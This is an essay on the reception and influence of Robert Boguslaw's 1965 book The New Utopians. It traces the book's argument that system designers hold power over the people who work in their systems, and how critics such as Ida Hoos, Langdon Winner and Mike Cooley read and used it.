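# Reception and Influence of Robert Boguslaw's The New Utopians

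## What the book argued in 1965

Robert Boguslaw's *The New Utopians: A Study of System Design and Social Change* (1965) argues that the people who design large computer-based systems do the work that utopian writers once did. An engineer who designs an air-defence network or an airline's booking system also determines how the people in it will work and which decisions they may make. Boguslaw called such designers the new utopians.

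Boguslaw was an American sociologist who worked at the System Development Corporation, a non-profit company in Santa Monica, California. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, split the company off in 1957 to write programs and train crews for air defence. Boguslaw later became a professor of sociology at Washington University in St. Louis.

A few computer systems in 1965 were large enough to shape many people's working days. The biggest was SAGE, the air-defence network for which Boguslaw's employer wrote the programs. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to computer centres, where operators watched the tracks on screens, picked out a blip with a light-sensitive gun and pressed buttons to assign a fighter to it. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, let agents across the country sell seats from one central record. Besides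 the machine, the designers of both systems had to plan what the operator would see, which buttons the console would have and what the next person along would do. Boguslaw used "system design" to mean planning people, machines and procedures as one working whole.

Systems analysis, a neighbouring term, means roughly the quantitative comparison of policies or designs, but even its practitioners could not agree on a definition. Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley, traced it in *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems* (1967) to operations research, a set of mathematical methods that military planners took up in the Second World War to get the most out of limited resources. She complained that people used "systems design", "systems study" and "systems engineering" interchangeably. Operations research suited problems with a clear goal and measurable alternatives.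 Some authorities on systems analysis also insisted on a clear goal at the outset, while others thought that finding the goal was the whole purpose. The label later spread further, and in *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* Hoos treated cost-benefit analysis, risk analysis and technology assessment as other names for the same thing.

Boguslaw's subject was topical because these methods were spreading from military to civilian work. California hired aerospace companies to study crime, waste management, mass transportation and the state's information handling, and later added welfare. According to Hoos, Governor Edmund Brown suggested that the know-how that could put a man on the moon might also help Dad get to work on time.

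### The old utopias and the new

Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) describes an island where nobody owns property and everyone works a six-hour day. Later writers planned communities around shared labour, science or the right kind of schooling. Boguslaw read these books as system designs. More and his successors specified a complete arrangement in advance, from outside, and assigned its inhabitants the roles it required. They dealt with human failings largely by planning societies where those failings would not arise.

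Boguslaw saw the same habits in the computer designers. They too started from scratch where they could, and saw the muddle of existing institutions as something to design away. But he thought they had lost the humanitarian purpose of Thomas More and his successors, who wanted people to live better, and had made efficiency their ruling value instead.

The new utopians' solutions also called for fewer people in the system and less responsibility for those who remained. McLuhan and Nevitt (1972), in *Ultima Laputa*, a passage of *Take Today*, reported that the new utopians were concerned with "non-people and with people substitutes". A classical utopia would have been pointless without inhabitants, but many designers of an air-defence network would have considered it an improvement if it needed no operators.

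An obvious weakness of the comparison is that More's island was never built, and he may not have wanted it to be. Unlike More, the designers of SAGE had a customer, a budget and a delivery date, and they had to answer to generals. So they were less free than a utopian author, but their choices mattered more because thousands of people had to work in the system they built.

### Four ways to design a system

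Boguslaw distinguished four approaches to system design by where the designer begins: formalist, heuristic, operating unit and ad hoc. They apply to a utopia as well as to a computer installation.

A formalist begins with a model. The designer might assume that six calls come in every hour at random, and that each call ties up an ambulance for 50 minutes on average. On average, then, five ambulances are busy at any moment, so a fleet of five is too small to cope when calls bunch together. The standard formula for queues shows that about a third of callers will have to wait for a free ambulance if there are seven, and about a sixth if there are eight. The city can then decide whether the shorter queue is worth the price of the eighth ambulance.

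This approach is elegant, and it works as long as the model fits. In a passage that Hoos quotes, Boguslaw set out three requirements for a complete mathematical model of a real system. First, the designer must have accurately predicted the range of situations in which the system will act. Second, the designer must have predicted the states of the system itself, which here means knowing which crews will be free, and where. Third, there must be a mathematical technique that can solve the resulting model. A motorway pile-up violates the first requirement, because twenty calls arrive together and the assumption of randomness fails. A dead radio violates the second. If the designer adds bridges, rush hours and crews of differing skill, the neat formula no longer applies.

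Hoos thought that designers of missiles and rockets could meet these conditions but that designers of social programmes could not, because too many of the variables are hard to measure or even identify. A dispatch centre falls somewhere between, because the queueing model can reasonably guide how many ambulances to buy for an ordinary day but is of little help in deciding what to do in a flood.

A heuristic designer begins with principles for action, such as "send the nearest free ambulance" and "never leave a district with no cover", and accepts that no model will cover everything. The great advantage of these principles is that dispatchers can follow them even in a flood that nobody foresaw. But they do not guarantee a good result, and they can conflict, since the nearest free ambulance may be the last one in its district. Someone has to rank the principles, and that ranking determines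 which neighbourhood is left short of ambulances.

In the operating unit approach, the designer starts with the components, human or mechanical, and chooses or shapes them to perform in specified ways. The city would recruit dispatchers who can classify a call within 40 seconds, drill them until they do it reliably, and buy a switchboard with a known capacity. The capabilities of the centre then follow from those of its units. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a utopia of this type, in which planners condition children from infancy and expect well-made members to produce a good community. The approach lists people and equipment together as parts, each with its own performance figures. Boguslaw's satirical treatment of human beings as components is part of his discussion of this approach, and critics later argued over it.

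An ad hoc designer starts from the dispatch centre as it stands today, without a model, principles or specified components. Callers complain that the line is engaged, so the city adds lines. The extra calls swamp the dispatchers, so it hires two more, then finds it has no room for them. Most organisations grow this way, and the advantage is that each step addresses a problem somebody actually has. But the approach takes the present arrangement as given. If the ambulance stations are all in the wrong part of town, no series of small repairs is likely to move them.

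A real centre would mix all four approaches, but the classification is still useful because each starting point hides a different decision. The formalist's values are in the assumptions and in the quantity the model minimises. The operating unit designer's values are in the job description, where few people outside the personnel office are likely to look.

### How a designer's categories become power

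The book's most influential argument is that design is a form of power. The dispatch centre again serves as the illustration.

A computer can only process what someone has put into a form it accepts, so the designer draws up a list of categories, say eight incident codes. Suppose an old man who lives alone has fallen at home and is unhurt but cannot get up. None of the codes describes his situation, so the dispatcher enters "other".

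The designer also fixes the permitted responses. The dispatcher can use the console to send an ambulance with sirens, send one without, or advise the caller to ring a doctor. The dispatcher knows that a neighbour with a key would solve the problem in five minutes, but the console has no button for that. The designer then ties codes to responses, and "other" goes to the bottom of the queue. The man waits three hours, although nobody in the room decided that he should, because somebody at a meeting a year earlier had to put the eight codes in order.

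The decision then affects the city's records. The monthly report counts incidents by code and lists heart attacks, road accidents and a few cases marked "other". The city therefore has no figures on old people who fall when it draws up the next budget.

Boguslaw concluded that whoever specifies what a system can distinguish holds a great deal of power over the people who use it, even without official authority or weapons. He called this force. A design that removes an option a person would otherwise have had constrains that person as an order would, and is harder to argue with because no one is giving the order.

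This sets Boguslaw's designers apart from the technocrats, an older group with similar training. Technocracy means rule by scientific and technical experts, and it had an organised American following during the Depression. Howard Scott, who helped found the Committee on Technocracy at Columbia University, defined it as "government by science, social control through the power of technique" (quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2021). His movement openly wanted experts to govern, and anyone could oppose it. The new utopians made no such demand and, on Boguslaw's account, acquired power over other people's conduct in the course of doing a technical job.

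Hoos gives good reason to doubt that designers only build what their customers order. Officials in California struggled to specify what they wanted. Detailed requests drew replies that repeated them item by item, and general requests drew vague promises. Charles Hitch, whom admirers called the father of systems analysis, reported that RAND had never begun a major system study with satisfactory objectives. If the customer cannot state the goal, the analyst supplies one, along with a view of what counts as a cost and who should bear it. Hoos added that the public rarely challenges figures produced by a computer, even when the data fed into it are bad.

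A harder objection is that printed forms limited clerks to a fixed set of boxes long before computers. That is true, so the argument is about classification in general. But a clerk can write a note in the margin for a colleague to read, which a program that accepts only eight codes doesn't allow. Dispatchers would no doubt find a way around this, perhaps by entering "chest pain" for the man on the floor. Such tricks limit the designer's power, but they create false records and some risk for dispatchers who get caught.

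### Remedy and tone

Boguslaw was much better at identifying the problem than at proposing a solution. He held that technical skill does not answer the main questions about computerised utopias, which concern values and who has the power to build their own into a system. He contrasted this power with a common idea of democracy, in which people have a share in the decisions that govern their lives. Manufacturers, engineers, programmers and their corporate or government customers were specifying the new systems among themselves, and Boguslaw wanted that to trouble his readers. He did not work out what should replace this arrangement, such as a public review of designs or a veto for the workforce.

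The book's tone is harder to pin down than its thesis. Near the end, Boguslaw warned that the new utopian movement, driven by the wish to master nature, could also extend some people's control over others. Yet he wrote much of the book in the designers' own language, explaining each approach on its own terms, as a textbook would, and often leaving his irony unmarked. By the time *The New Utopians* was back in print in 1980, at least one prominent critic had taken its satire on human components as a sign of Boguslaw's own sympathies. The suspicion is understandable, because he had spent years among these designers and treated their problems as real ones that somebody had to solve.

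## Reviews and first readers, 1965 to 1976

Maynard W. Shelly's review of *The New Utopians* was among the first, appearing in *Naval Research Logistics Quarterly* in 1965, the year the book came out (volume 12, pages 341–342). The US Office of Naval Research published the quarterly for military planners who worked on the mathematics of supply, such as how many spare parts to stock or how to schedule ships. Many of its readers were formalists in Boguslaw's sense, since they started from a mathematical model. The citation shows that a journal for practitioners gave the book two pages, but not whether Shelly took it as a warning or a guide. Sociology and management journals regularly covered books of this kind, so other reviews may well exist.

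### A prize from sociologists

The response of social scientists is clearer, because some of them gave the book a prize. The Society for the Study of Social Problems, an American association of sociologists, gives an annual book award named after C. Wright Mills, who argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that a small circle of corporate, military and political leaders made the country's main decisions. A list of winners at Minnesota State University Moorhead, *C. Wright Mills Award*, gives *The New Utopians* as the winner for 1965. That attribution comes from the university, not the society. Wilds (2023), in *Latest SSSP News* on the society's site, dates the first award to 1964, which would make Boguslaw the second winner.

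The prize alone doesn't show why the committee chose the book. SSSP's *2015 C. Wright Mills Award Finalists* lists criteria for a winning book, including that it "critically addresses an issue of contemporary public importance" and brings a fresh perspective to that issue. If the 1965 committee used similar criteria, it must have read Boguslaw as a social critic. But those criteria date from half a century later, and the committee may also have admired the book for its learning or wit.

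The choice looks unusual beside the other early winners. David Matza won for 1964 with a book on juvenile delinquency and Jerome Skolnick for 1966 with one on the police. Over the next five years the prize went to studies of streetcorner men, delinquency research, a slum, anonymous sex in public places, skid-row alcoholics and public welfare. Nearly all of these books were about poor people, people in trouble with the law, or the officials who dealt with them. Boguslaw wrote about well-paid engineers, whom hardly anyone considered a social problem. By choosing his book, the committee accepted that the design of a computer system could be a social problem.

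### Seligman's "new breed of utopians"

The Library of Congress classed The New Utopians under HD6331, the number for machinery and its effects on labour, alongside many 1960s works on whether automation would put people out of work.

Ben B. Seligman (1966), a labour economist, contributed to that debate with a review of a book by the socialist writer Michael Harrington in *Partisan Review*, a New York literary and political quarterly. He warned of "a new breed of utopians" made up of scientists, engineers, systems men, computer experts and "corporate oligarchs". Unlike the "gentle dreamers of the past", he argued, they were close to making their fantasies come true. In his view, they wanted reliability, and because human beings are unreliable, pursuing efficiency required them to ignore what happened to people.

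Almost every element of this is also in Boguslaw: the name, the contrast with older and kinder utopians, the rule of efficiency, and the human being as a troublesome component. Earlier in the review, Seligman had traced modern technology to an urge to control nature and complained that it greatly increased the capacity of the few to control the many. Boguslaw makes the same connection in his closing warning. The book was only months old, and the similarities suggest that Seligman may have just read it.

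The passage does not name Boguslaw, however, and Seligman had been working on the subject for some time. His essay *Automation and the State*, written for Commentary in about 1964, counted 20,000 computers in use in the United States by 1963 and cited a government estimate that technological advance had eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. With those interests, he could have arrived at "utopians" on his own, since the word was a common insult for planners. Seligman's book on automation, *Most Notorious Victory*, was published in 1966, the same year as the review, and has 27 pages of notes. The review makes a debt to Boguslaw likely, and a reference to him in those notes would document it.

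Seligman and Boguslaw also disagreed about motive. In Seligman's version, the new utopians aim to control others, and the oligarchs are part of the plot. Boguslaw's designers gain that control as a by-product of technical work. This account is more disturbing, because replacing bad designers with well-meaning ones would not remove the problem.

This difference also affects the remedy. Harrington proposed collective ownership of technology, with a commitment to individual free choice, and Seligman thought the scheme "not unreasonable". It would change who profits from a machine but do less about the power that Boguslaw described, because the US government already owned SAGE, and SAGE's operators still worked within choices that other people had made. Collective ownership would help only if the owners also had some say in the design. Seligman put some of his hope in the human unreliability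 that designers complained about, since people might prove too complex to fit their systems.

### Hoos and the California studies

Hoos cited *The New Utopians* in a critique of systems analysis that she read to the American Astronautical Society in Dallas in May 1967. NASA had partly funded her research, and she was addressing the industry whose work she criticised. In a single footnote, to page 53, she credited Boguslaw with the three requirements for a complete mathematical model.

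Hoos took a technical explanation from the book and used it as a test that rockets could pass and social programmes could not. She neither praised nor faulted the book. Although she was one of the sharpest critics of systems analysis, she used *The New Utopians* much as an engineering student might, as a sound account of how modelling works. Her example shows that calling the book a "warning" or a "guide" settles little, because a reader can use its guidance to criticise the people it describes.

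The rest of her paper does not mention Boguslaw, but parts of it bear closely on his argument about categories. Hoos had watched engineers and welfare professionals handle the same records, and thought they meant different things by "data". The engineer regarded data as inanimate material to arrange so that the system ran efficiently. The professional saw the people in the records, and wanted the system to serve them even if that meant taking them outside its bounds or shutting it down. On Hoos's account, if a family's circumstances do not fit any of the permitted entries, the engineer is inclined to make the record fit, while the professional is inclined to make an exception for the family.

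In the ambulance centre example, a man suffers because the system has no category for him. Hoos also worried about people whom a system does categorize. She believed that a national information system was well advanced, with details of every American's schooling, politics, credit and medical history. Someone with no criminal conviction could still attract official attention just for matching the profile of a "risk" population. Hoos overestimated how near this was, and the national data centre that federal officials were then proposing never opened. But her example extends Boguslaw's point, since a designer who draws up a category can harm the people inside it as well as those it leaves out.

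An engineer on California's crime study agreed with more of this than might be expected. The engineer told Hoos's team that in a society with comprehensive electronic surveillance, people would have to put a price on their values and fight to have them included in the system, or the system would leave them out. That is close to Boguslaw's view of where systems omit values. But the engineer's solution still works within the model. Once privacy has a price, an analyst can weigh it against arrests, and enough arrests will outweigh it. Someone who thinks the police should not watch certain things at all would give up that position by naming a price.

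#### Studies that nobody carried out

Hoos's evidence also counts against Boguslaw in one important respect. Boguslaw wrote about systems that people built and then had to work in, but the California studies mostly produced reports, which constrain nobody until someone acts on them. Hoos described administrators left with a pile of plastic-bound volumes full of tables and charts.

Officials still had good reasons to commission such studies. A study could give them a "scientific" justification for something they already wanted to do, or let them get around opponents in their own departments. If they wanted to do nothing, handing the problem to outside experts protected them from being accused of delay. An agency was also safer requesting a study itself than having its superiors order one, because it could adopt the findings that suited it and have an in-house committee dispose of the rest.

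The analyst here looks more like a useful contractor than a ruler. Boguslaw's claim about the power of designers is therefore strongest for systems in daily operation, such as SAGE or an airline's booking network, and much weaker for advice. An analyst who writes a report still has some influence, since choosing which alternatives to present steers the discussion, but the client decides whether to adopt any of them.

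Hoos did not think that this excused the analysts. In *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems*, presented in New York in October 1968 at an Association for Computing Machinery symposium on the problems of cities, Hoos (1968) gave three reasons why methods that work for rockets are hard to apply to social systems. First, nobody can define a social system neutrally. A welfare system looks different to its administrator, a recipient and a politician, and an analyst has to adopt somebody's view of it. Second, social problems have no end point. Nobody "solves" health or transport, so where a study starts and stops is arbitrary and usually depends on the government's budget for it. Third, there are no right or wrong answers against which to check a recommendation, whereas a rocket either reaches orbit or does not.

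The first reason is the most damaging because more data or a faster computer would not help. Hoos held that the method provides only the form of an analysis, while the analyst supplies its content and decides to leave out whatever is hard to measure. Boguslaw had argued that the designer's power lay in the same sort of decision.

In the same talk Hoos complained that systems experts ignored jurisdictional boundaries and skipped over the intervening years to plan for the year 2000. "Playing utopian games is easy", she remarked. She had cited Boguslaw's book seventeen months earlier and may have had it in mind, but she did not name him. She used "utopian" in its everyday sense of planning without regard for practical obstacles, whereas Boguslaw feared utopians who were practical enough to get their designs built.

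#### Who should take part

Hoos made more definite recommendations than Boguslaw. She argued that public officials had to learn to state their own objectives, or people who knew and cared less about those objectives would do it for them. She thought every study needed specialists in the subject, including behavioural scientists, to be constantly involved, and she criticised her fellow sociologists for having stayed out. In her view, they had been so anxious to build a science of society that they avoided questions of value, and they could hardly blame engineers for moving into the area they had left.

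Hoos's proposal is sensible, and it would have caught some of the elementary mistakes she described. In California, the aerospace companies gave members of their study teams titles such as "demography specialist" on the basis of an undergraduate minor at best. But the proposal adds more experts and does not clearly include welfare recipients or commuters. Boguslaw objected that designers and their customers were deciding among themselves how other people would live. A sociologist might speak up for those people, but might also become another designer. Boguslaw offered no plan, but on this point he had asked for more than Hoos did.

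Hoos expanded her critique into a book, *Systems Analysis in Public Policy*, in 1972. Its argument is recognisably the same as in the two talks, with cases from health and education added to those from welfare and crime. The evidence for her use of Boguslaw is still the 1967 footnote, which shows that she had read him and found him reliable on models. It does not show that she got her view of systems analysis from him, and she based that view on what she had watched happen in California.

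### A paperback and a satirical reading

Prentice-Hall also issued *The New Utopians* as a paperback in its Spectrum series, with one edition listed for December 1968. A cheap edition three years after the first suggests that the publisher saw a market beyond specialists, but it doesn't show how many people bought the paperback.

In 1972 the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan and his co-author Barrington Nevitt used Boguslaw's phrase "people substitutes" in a passage called "Ultima Laputa". Laputa is the flying island in Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, where the ruling class thinks of little but mathematics and music. A tailor there measures Gulliver with a quadrant and makes him a suit that does not fit, and the king can hold the island over a rebellious town to deprive it of sun and rain. McLuhan and Nevitt evidently read the phrase as satire of the designers, a reading that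 the political theorist Langdon Winner disputed in 1977.

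## Winner's attack, the reissue and the critics of automation, 1977 to the 1980s

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) called *The New Utopians* a "panegyric" for systems analysts, written "under the guise of warning the public" about them. Winner wrote that technocratic writers often use a stern warning to mask wholehearted endorsement, because signs of a new power impress readers but half-hearted worries about it do not. The charge takes up two sentences in a book of nearly four hundred pages, and the index lists Boguslaw only for that page.

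Winner's note cites Boguslaw's book as a whole, without a quotation or page number, so readers cannot tell which of its 213 pages gave him this impression. The same note cites *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973) by the sociologist Daniel Bell, who expected scientists, mathematicians, economists and computer engineers to replace businessmen as society's dominant figures. Bell is the easier target because he was forecasting who would lead, while Boguslaw was describing what designers already did at work.

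### Why Winner distrusted warnings

Winner made the charge in a chapter on technocratic writing since the seventeenth century, which helps explain it. He began with Francis Bacon's unfinished utopia *New Atlantis*, where a scientific academy decides which of its discoveries to reveal to the state. Henri de Saint-Simon, a French social theorist who wrote after the Revolution, proposed a parliament whose first chamber would consist of two hundred engineers and a smaller number of poets, architects and musicians. They would plan the country's affairs, mathematicians and scientists would review the plans, and industrialists would carry them out. None of these people would be elected. The American economist Thorstein Veblen later wanted engineers to run industry without the industrialists, who he argued sabotaged production for profit.

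Winner noticed that whenever a new technique appeared, someone wrote a manifesto or a novel about the new aristocracy it would bring to power. These writers always left out most of the population, whom they thought too ignorant to take part. Winner placed Boguslaw directly after Frederick W. Taylor, whose *Principles of Scientific Management* he read as a justification for a new class of factory managers. On this reading, Boguslaw did the same for systems analysts.

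Winner had some grounds for suspecting that people used warnings as advertising. He cited Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* and Marshall McLuhan and Quentin Fiore's *The Medium Is the Massage* as examples, and observed that American corporations had for a while made technology a theme of their public relations. Don Fabun originally wrote *Dynamics of Change* to promote Kaiser Aluminum, and Prentice-Hall, Boguslaw's publisher, brought it out in 1967.

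Systems analysts could certainly have enjoyed *The New Utopians*, which presented Thomas More as their predecessor and credited them with a power over other people that they may never have noticed. But if praise of experts is endorsement and a warning about them is disguised endorsement, as Winner's reasoning implies, then any author who thinks experts are powerful is endorsing them. The same charge could be made against Winner, who spent several chapters arguing that modern technology governs how people live. A critic needs evidence of the author's attitude to tell a disguised endorsement from a real warning, and Winner offered none.

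### The passage on human components

The sentences that McLuhan and Nevitt quoted from Boguslaw in 1972 are some evidence that he was not promoting systems analysis. As William Kuhns reproduces them in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, the new utopians' solutions call for "decreases in the number and in the scope of responsibility of human beings". The tone is flat enough for a technical report, but someone selling systems analysis would also mention benefits to the customer, such as speed or lower costs, and Boguslaw mentions only what people lose. The phrase "people substitutes" would also have been a poor way to sell it. Kuhns files the extract under "Warnings", although some of the menace comes from the heading McLuhan and Nevitt gave it, "Where Men Are Faceless Tentacles of Computers".

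The satire on human components is better evidence. It comes from Boguslaw's account of the operating unit approach, in which a designer starts from parts with known performance. Boguslaw treats people as a material, like metal parts or electric power, and lists their disadvantages. They are fragile, they get tired and ill, they die, and they are often stupid and unreliable. They also sometimes try to redesign the system themselves, which he calls unforgivable in a material.

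An engineer could have written most of that list in earnest. Engineers who designed cockpits and radar rooms did compare people with machines, and memory and fatigue were standard headings in those comparisons. But the last item is a complaint that makes sense only if the components are people with opinions of their own, since nobody forgives or blames a copper wire. Boguslaw was mocking the designer for pretending until then that the components were not people.

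The joke is easy to miss, however, because it depends on the final item, and a reader who stops a sentence early sees an apparently sincere list of human defects. Boguslaw did not signal his irony here, as he did not elsewhere in the book. Someone who already suspected him of admiring systems analysts could easily have taken the passage as proof, though Winner did not say he had it in mind.

A milder version of Winner's complaint would have been fair. In his introduction, Winner mocked social scientists who show that a technology could do great good or great evil, announce that mankind must now decide, and stop. "Poor mankind", he wrote, is "still left holding the bag". Boguslaw does something similar when he asks whose values go into a system but proposes no way to decide. This leaves his argument unfinished, but that is much less serious than secretly working for the other side.

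### Power without an elite

Winner argued more broadly that technocratic writers misunderstand power by imagining a united group of experts rising to the top of society. Political scientists had looked for such a group, using the usual signs of an elite: similar backgrounds, a common ideology, a desire for general power, an ability to act together, and direct access to positions of command. They found plenty of experts who gave advice or lobbied for their own professions, but no such group.

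Technocracy Inc., Howard Scott's movement, was the one organised attempt at rule by technical experts, and it failed. It sent caravans of identical grey cars across the country, carrying hundreds of men in grey suits. According to Winner, it found some enthusiastic support in Pismo Beach, California, but the public and the engineers ignored it. He used Wittgenstein's phrase "a picture held us captive" to explain why the idea of a technical elite persisted anyway. In his account, people think of society as having a top and a bottom, so they expect anyone with new power to be visible at the top. He listed "new brahmins", "new mandarins", "new priesthood" and "new utopians" among the titles that encouraged this expectation.

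This is a reasonable criticism of Boguslaw's title, and some unease is also reasonable about his closing pages, where he writes of a new utopian movement, which suggests that the designers had a common goal. But his main argument does not depend on there being an elite. The designers of SAGE, the air-defence network, shared some training and a lot of jargon. They had no evident wish to govern the country, and generals held the positions of command. They would fail the political scientists' test about as badly as Technocracy Inc. did, but they still determined what thousands of operators could see on a screen and which buttons they could press.

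Winner thought that representative government was under threat even if the experts formed no elite and never met, agreed on anything or wanted power. Liberals hope that if voters cannot follow the technical decisions that affect them, their elected representatives will. The technocratic reply is that representatives are no better equipped, and will go on voting while the real decisions are made elsewhere. Boguslaw had much the same worry about democracy.

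#### Technology as legislation

Winner's views are closest to Boguslaw's in the final chapter of *Autonomous Technology*. Winner argued there that technology is itself legislation, because technical arrangements shape what people do much as laws would. Most reformers, he wrote, think instead that technology requires legislation, meaning rules to limit pollution, noise or accidents. In his view, societies were acquiring a new constitution piece by piece, with almost no debate.

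Boguslaw had made a narrower version of this argument twelve years earlier. By Winner's definition, the ambulance centre's list of eight incident codes is a law, although nobody voted for it. The book Winner had dismissed as propaganda therefore anticipated one of his own main ideas. Nothing suggests that he took the idea from it, since his only reference to Boguslaw is hostile and concerns a different subject.

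Boguslaw and Winner disagreed about how much depends on the designer. Boguslaw held particular people responsible, so a citizen who objected to the order of the incident codes could in principle find the meeting that set it and ask for a change. Winner blamed a general sleepwalking, equally common across the political left, right and centre, and he thought that using a technology at all mattered far more than how people used it. Someone persuaded by Winner would not only redesign the dispatcher's console, as Boguslaw's argument suggests, but also ask how the city had come to depend on one.

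Boguslaw's view is more useful for the immediate work of running an ambulance service. Winner's view helps explain why better designers might change less than expected, since a new console would still have to fit the telephone network, the hospital's computer and the city's accounts.

Winner was also more specific about remedies, though he offered them reluctantly, as things he "could" suggest, and thought most proposals looked trivial beside the problem. He suggested that the people who will live with a technology should help plan it, that non-experts should be able to understand it, and that users should be able to change it later. He also thought a design should be judged less favourably if it makes people more dependent than another would. A dispatch centre that followed these principles might let its dispatchers add a ninth code on their own authority when they kept encountering old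 people who had fallen and could not get up. The monthly figures would then be harder to compare from year to year, but that real drawback is probably worth accepting.

### Back in print

*The New Utopians* was reissued in 1980 or 1981, apparently by Irvington Publishers of New York and with a new epilogue. Boguslaw could have used the reissue to answer Winner, whose book had come out in paperback in 1978, but it is unclear whether he did, or whether the reissue was reviewed. The publisher evidently thought that a fifteen-year-old book about air-defence consoles and booking systems could still sell, perhaps because far more people now worked with computers than in 1965. But the reissue is little evidence of who read the book or what they thought of it.

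### The critics of automation

By the 1980s, scholars often studied Boguslaw's subject in the machine shop. The historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) traced the history of numerical control, which makes a machine tool cut metal by following coded instructions. A rival method, record-playback, recorded a skilled machinist's movements and repeated them. Both methods automated the cutting, but numerical control usually moved the planning from the machinist to a programmer in an office.

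Noble also described designs that fell between the two. Electronic Control Systems sold a numerical control system with a keyboard desk that accepted information as it already appeared on drawings and in workshop instructions, so people trained on the shop floor could program it. Jack Rosenberg, who did much of the design, recalled that his customers' machines stayed busy while others stood idle for lack of tapes. John Dutcher of General Electric, a competitor, thought preparing tapes on the system would be very cumbersome for all but the simplest shapes. The system also left out the difficult calculation that corrects for the size of the cutting tool.

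This sort of comparison would have strengthened Boguslaw's case, because the designer's values hardly matter if only one design can do a job. Here engineers had several ways to make a machine cut metal automatically, and the choice among them affected whether machinists kept control of the planning. Dutcher's objections show that the choice also involved technical trade-offs, so an employer who preferred programmers in an office was not necessarily trying to weaken the machinists.

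In a note on the history of operations research and systems analysis, Noble listed *The New Utopians* with twelve other works, among them Hoos's *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* and a memoir by Philip Morse, a founder of American operations research. The list mixes critics with practitioners, and Noble did not say which he took Boguslaw to be. His index has no entry for Boguslaw. Like Hoos's footnote of 1967, the reference shows that a critic of automation considered the book a useful source on the field, but not how he read its satire. A management article of 1984 also listed the book among its references, along with *In Search of Excellence*, a best-seller about successful companies, but the listing alone does not show what the article's author thought of Boguslaw's argument.

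#### Cooley's unreliable but creative people

Mike Cooley, an Irish engineer and trade unionist who worked in Britain, came much closer to the passage on human components. In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) rejected the view, which he thought common among designers, that the best system leaves people the least to do because good design reduces uncertainty and human decisions create it. He argued that people also deal with uncertainty the designer failed to foresee, so a system that excludes them may run more smoothly in ordinary conditions but break down in unusual ones.

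Cooley accepted much of the designers' description of human beings, whom he called "slow, inconsistent, unreliable but highly creative", and of machines as the opposite on every count. But he objected to giving routine calculation to the computer and creative judgement to the person, because a designer moves between the two all the time and nobody can specify in advance when the creative part has to begin. Computers also produced figures so fast that people struggled to keep up. Cooley cited experiments in which an engineer's design efficiency at a screen fell by 30 to 40 per cent in the first hour and by 70 to 80 per cent in the second.

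His best example of a designer's power over other people is HARNESS, a computer system for architects. Architects could arrange its predetermined building elements around a circulation route on the screen but could not replace them with others. Architects in local government told a meeting of the British Computer Society that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years found it very hard to get ordinary design work afterwards, because employers thought they had lost their skills. Boguslaw's account of categories concerns what people can do while they are inside a system, but the system's limits continued to harm these architects after they had left it.

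Cooley also repeated a 1979 report from *American Machinist*, a trade journal, that described people with intellectual disabilities as the ideal operators of numerically controlled machines and mentioned a mental age of 12. Boguslaw's satirical designer had complained of components that tried to redesign the system, and the report recommended operators who seemed unlikely to try. A reader in the 1980s who saw such opinions in a trade journal could understandably have taken Boguslaw's satire literally.

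Yet Cooley's article does not mention Boguslaw in its text or its 40 references. Cooley cited his own book *Architect or Bee?* for the contrast between people and machines. For the idea that their abilities complement each other, he cited a paper that the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published in 1960, five years before *The New Utopians*. Engineers had been drawing up such comparisons for some time, and Cooley and Boguslaw could both have started from them, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

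Cooley used the work of Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer, as a model, and the passages he quoted from Rosenbrock do not refer to Boguslaw either. Rosenbrock thought that a computer could either give skilled designers better tools or break up their knowledge into "a sequence of simple choices" for less experienced staff. He called the second course a loss of nerve. To show that the first was practical, he built a program for designing control systems that displayed a design's stability, speed of response and sensitivity to disturbances, and left the engineer to judge what to change.

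Cooley and Rosenbrock went further than Boguslaw by trying to build the alternative. By 1987 Cooley was involved in a European project to design a manufacturing system around the skills of its workers. It had nine partners in three countries and £3.8 million of public money over three years. Another project, a medical expert system, was to show doctor and patient a range of treatments instead of a single recommendation, so that they would have to discuss the choice. That is an improvement on a console with three buttons. But somebody still has to decide which treatments to include, and a patient may never learn about an omitted treatment that they would have preferred.

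## Values in design and AI, 1990s to 2026

In the 1990s, computer researchers began to turn concerns like Cooley's into methods that design teams could follow. Their field, values in design, studies how technical designs favour some human values over others. Boguslaw had raised much the same question in 1965, but the best-known statement of it is an essay Winner published in 1980, three years after dismissing *The New Utopians*.

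### Winner's bridges and tomatoes

Winner's "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" describes two ways in which a technology can be political. In the first, a design settles an issue in a community, although engineers could have chosen a different design. In the second, the technology requires a certain kind of authority however engineers build it. Winner's clearest example of the second was the atomic bomb, which he thought required a strict chain of command.

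Winner's essay is famous for its account of the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's biography of the planner Robert Moses, wrote that Moses specified low bridges to keep out buses and the poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on them. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that the law already barred buses from the parkways. The bridges are therefore poor evidence of what Moses intended, though they would still have made that rule expensive to change later.

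Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester is closer to Boguslaw. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine so expensive that it suited only large farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner thought the researchers had favoured the biggest growers unintentionally while solving a technical problem, much as Boguslaw's designers acquire power over other people in the course of an ordinary job.

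### Whom the new field cited

Winner's essay does not cite Boguslaw, and neither do two later works where his influence would be likely to show. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, is a standard account of the field's best-known method, and Shilton's *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction* (2018) reviews 30 years of research on values in computing. Three works are a small sample, however. Borning and Muller, whom Shilton cites, found that the number of papers mentioning "human values" in one large computing library rose from 20 in 2000 to 113 in 2010. Shilton put the figure for 2017 at more than 210, and some of these papers may well cite the book.

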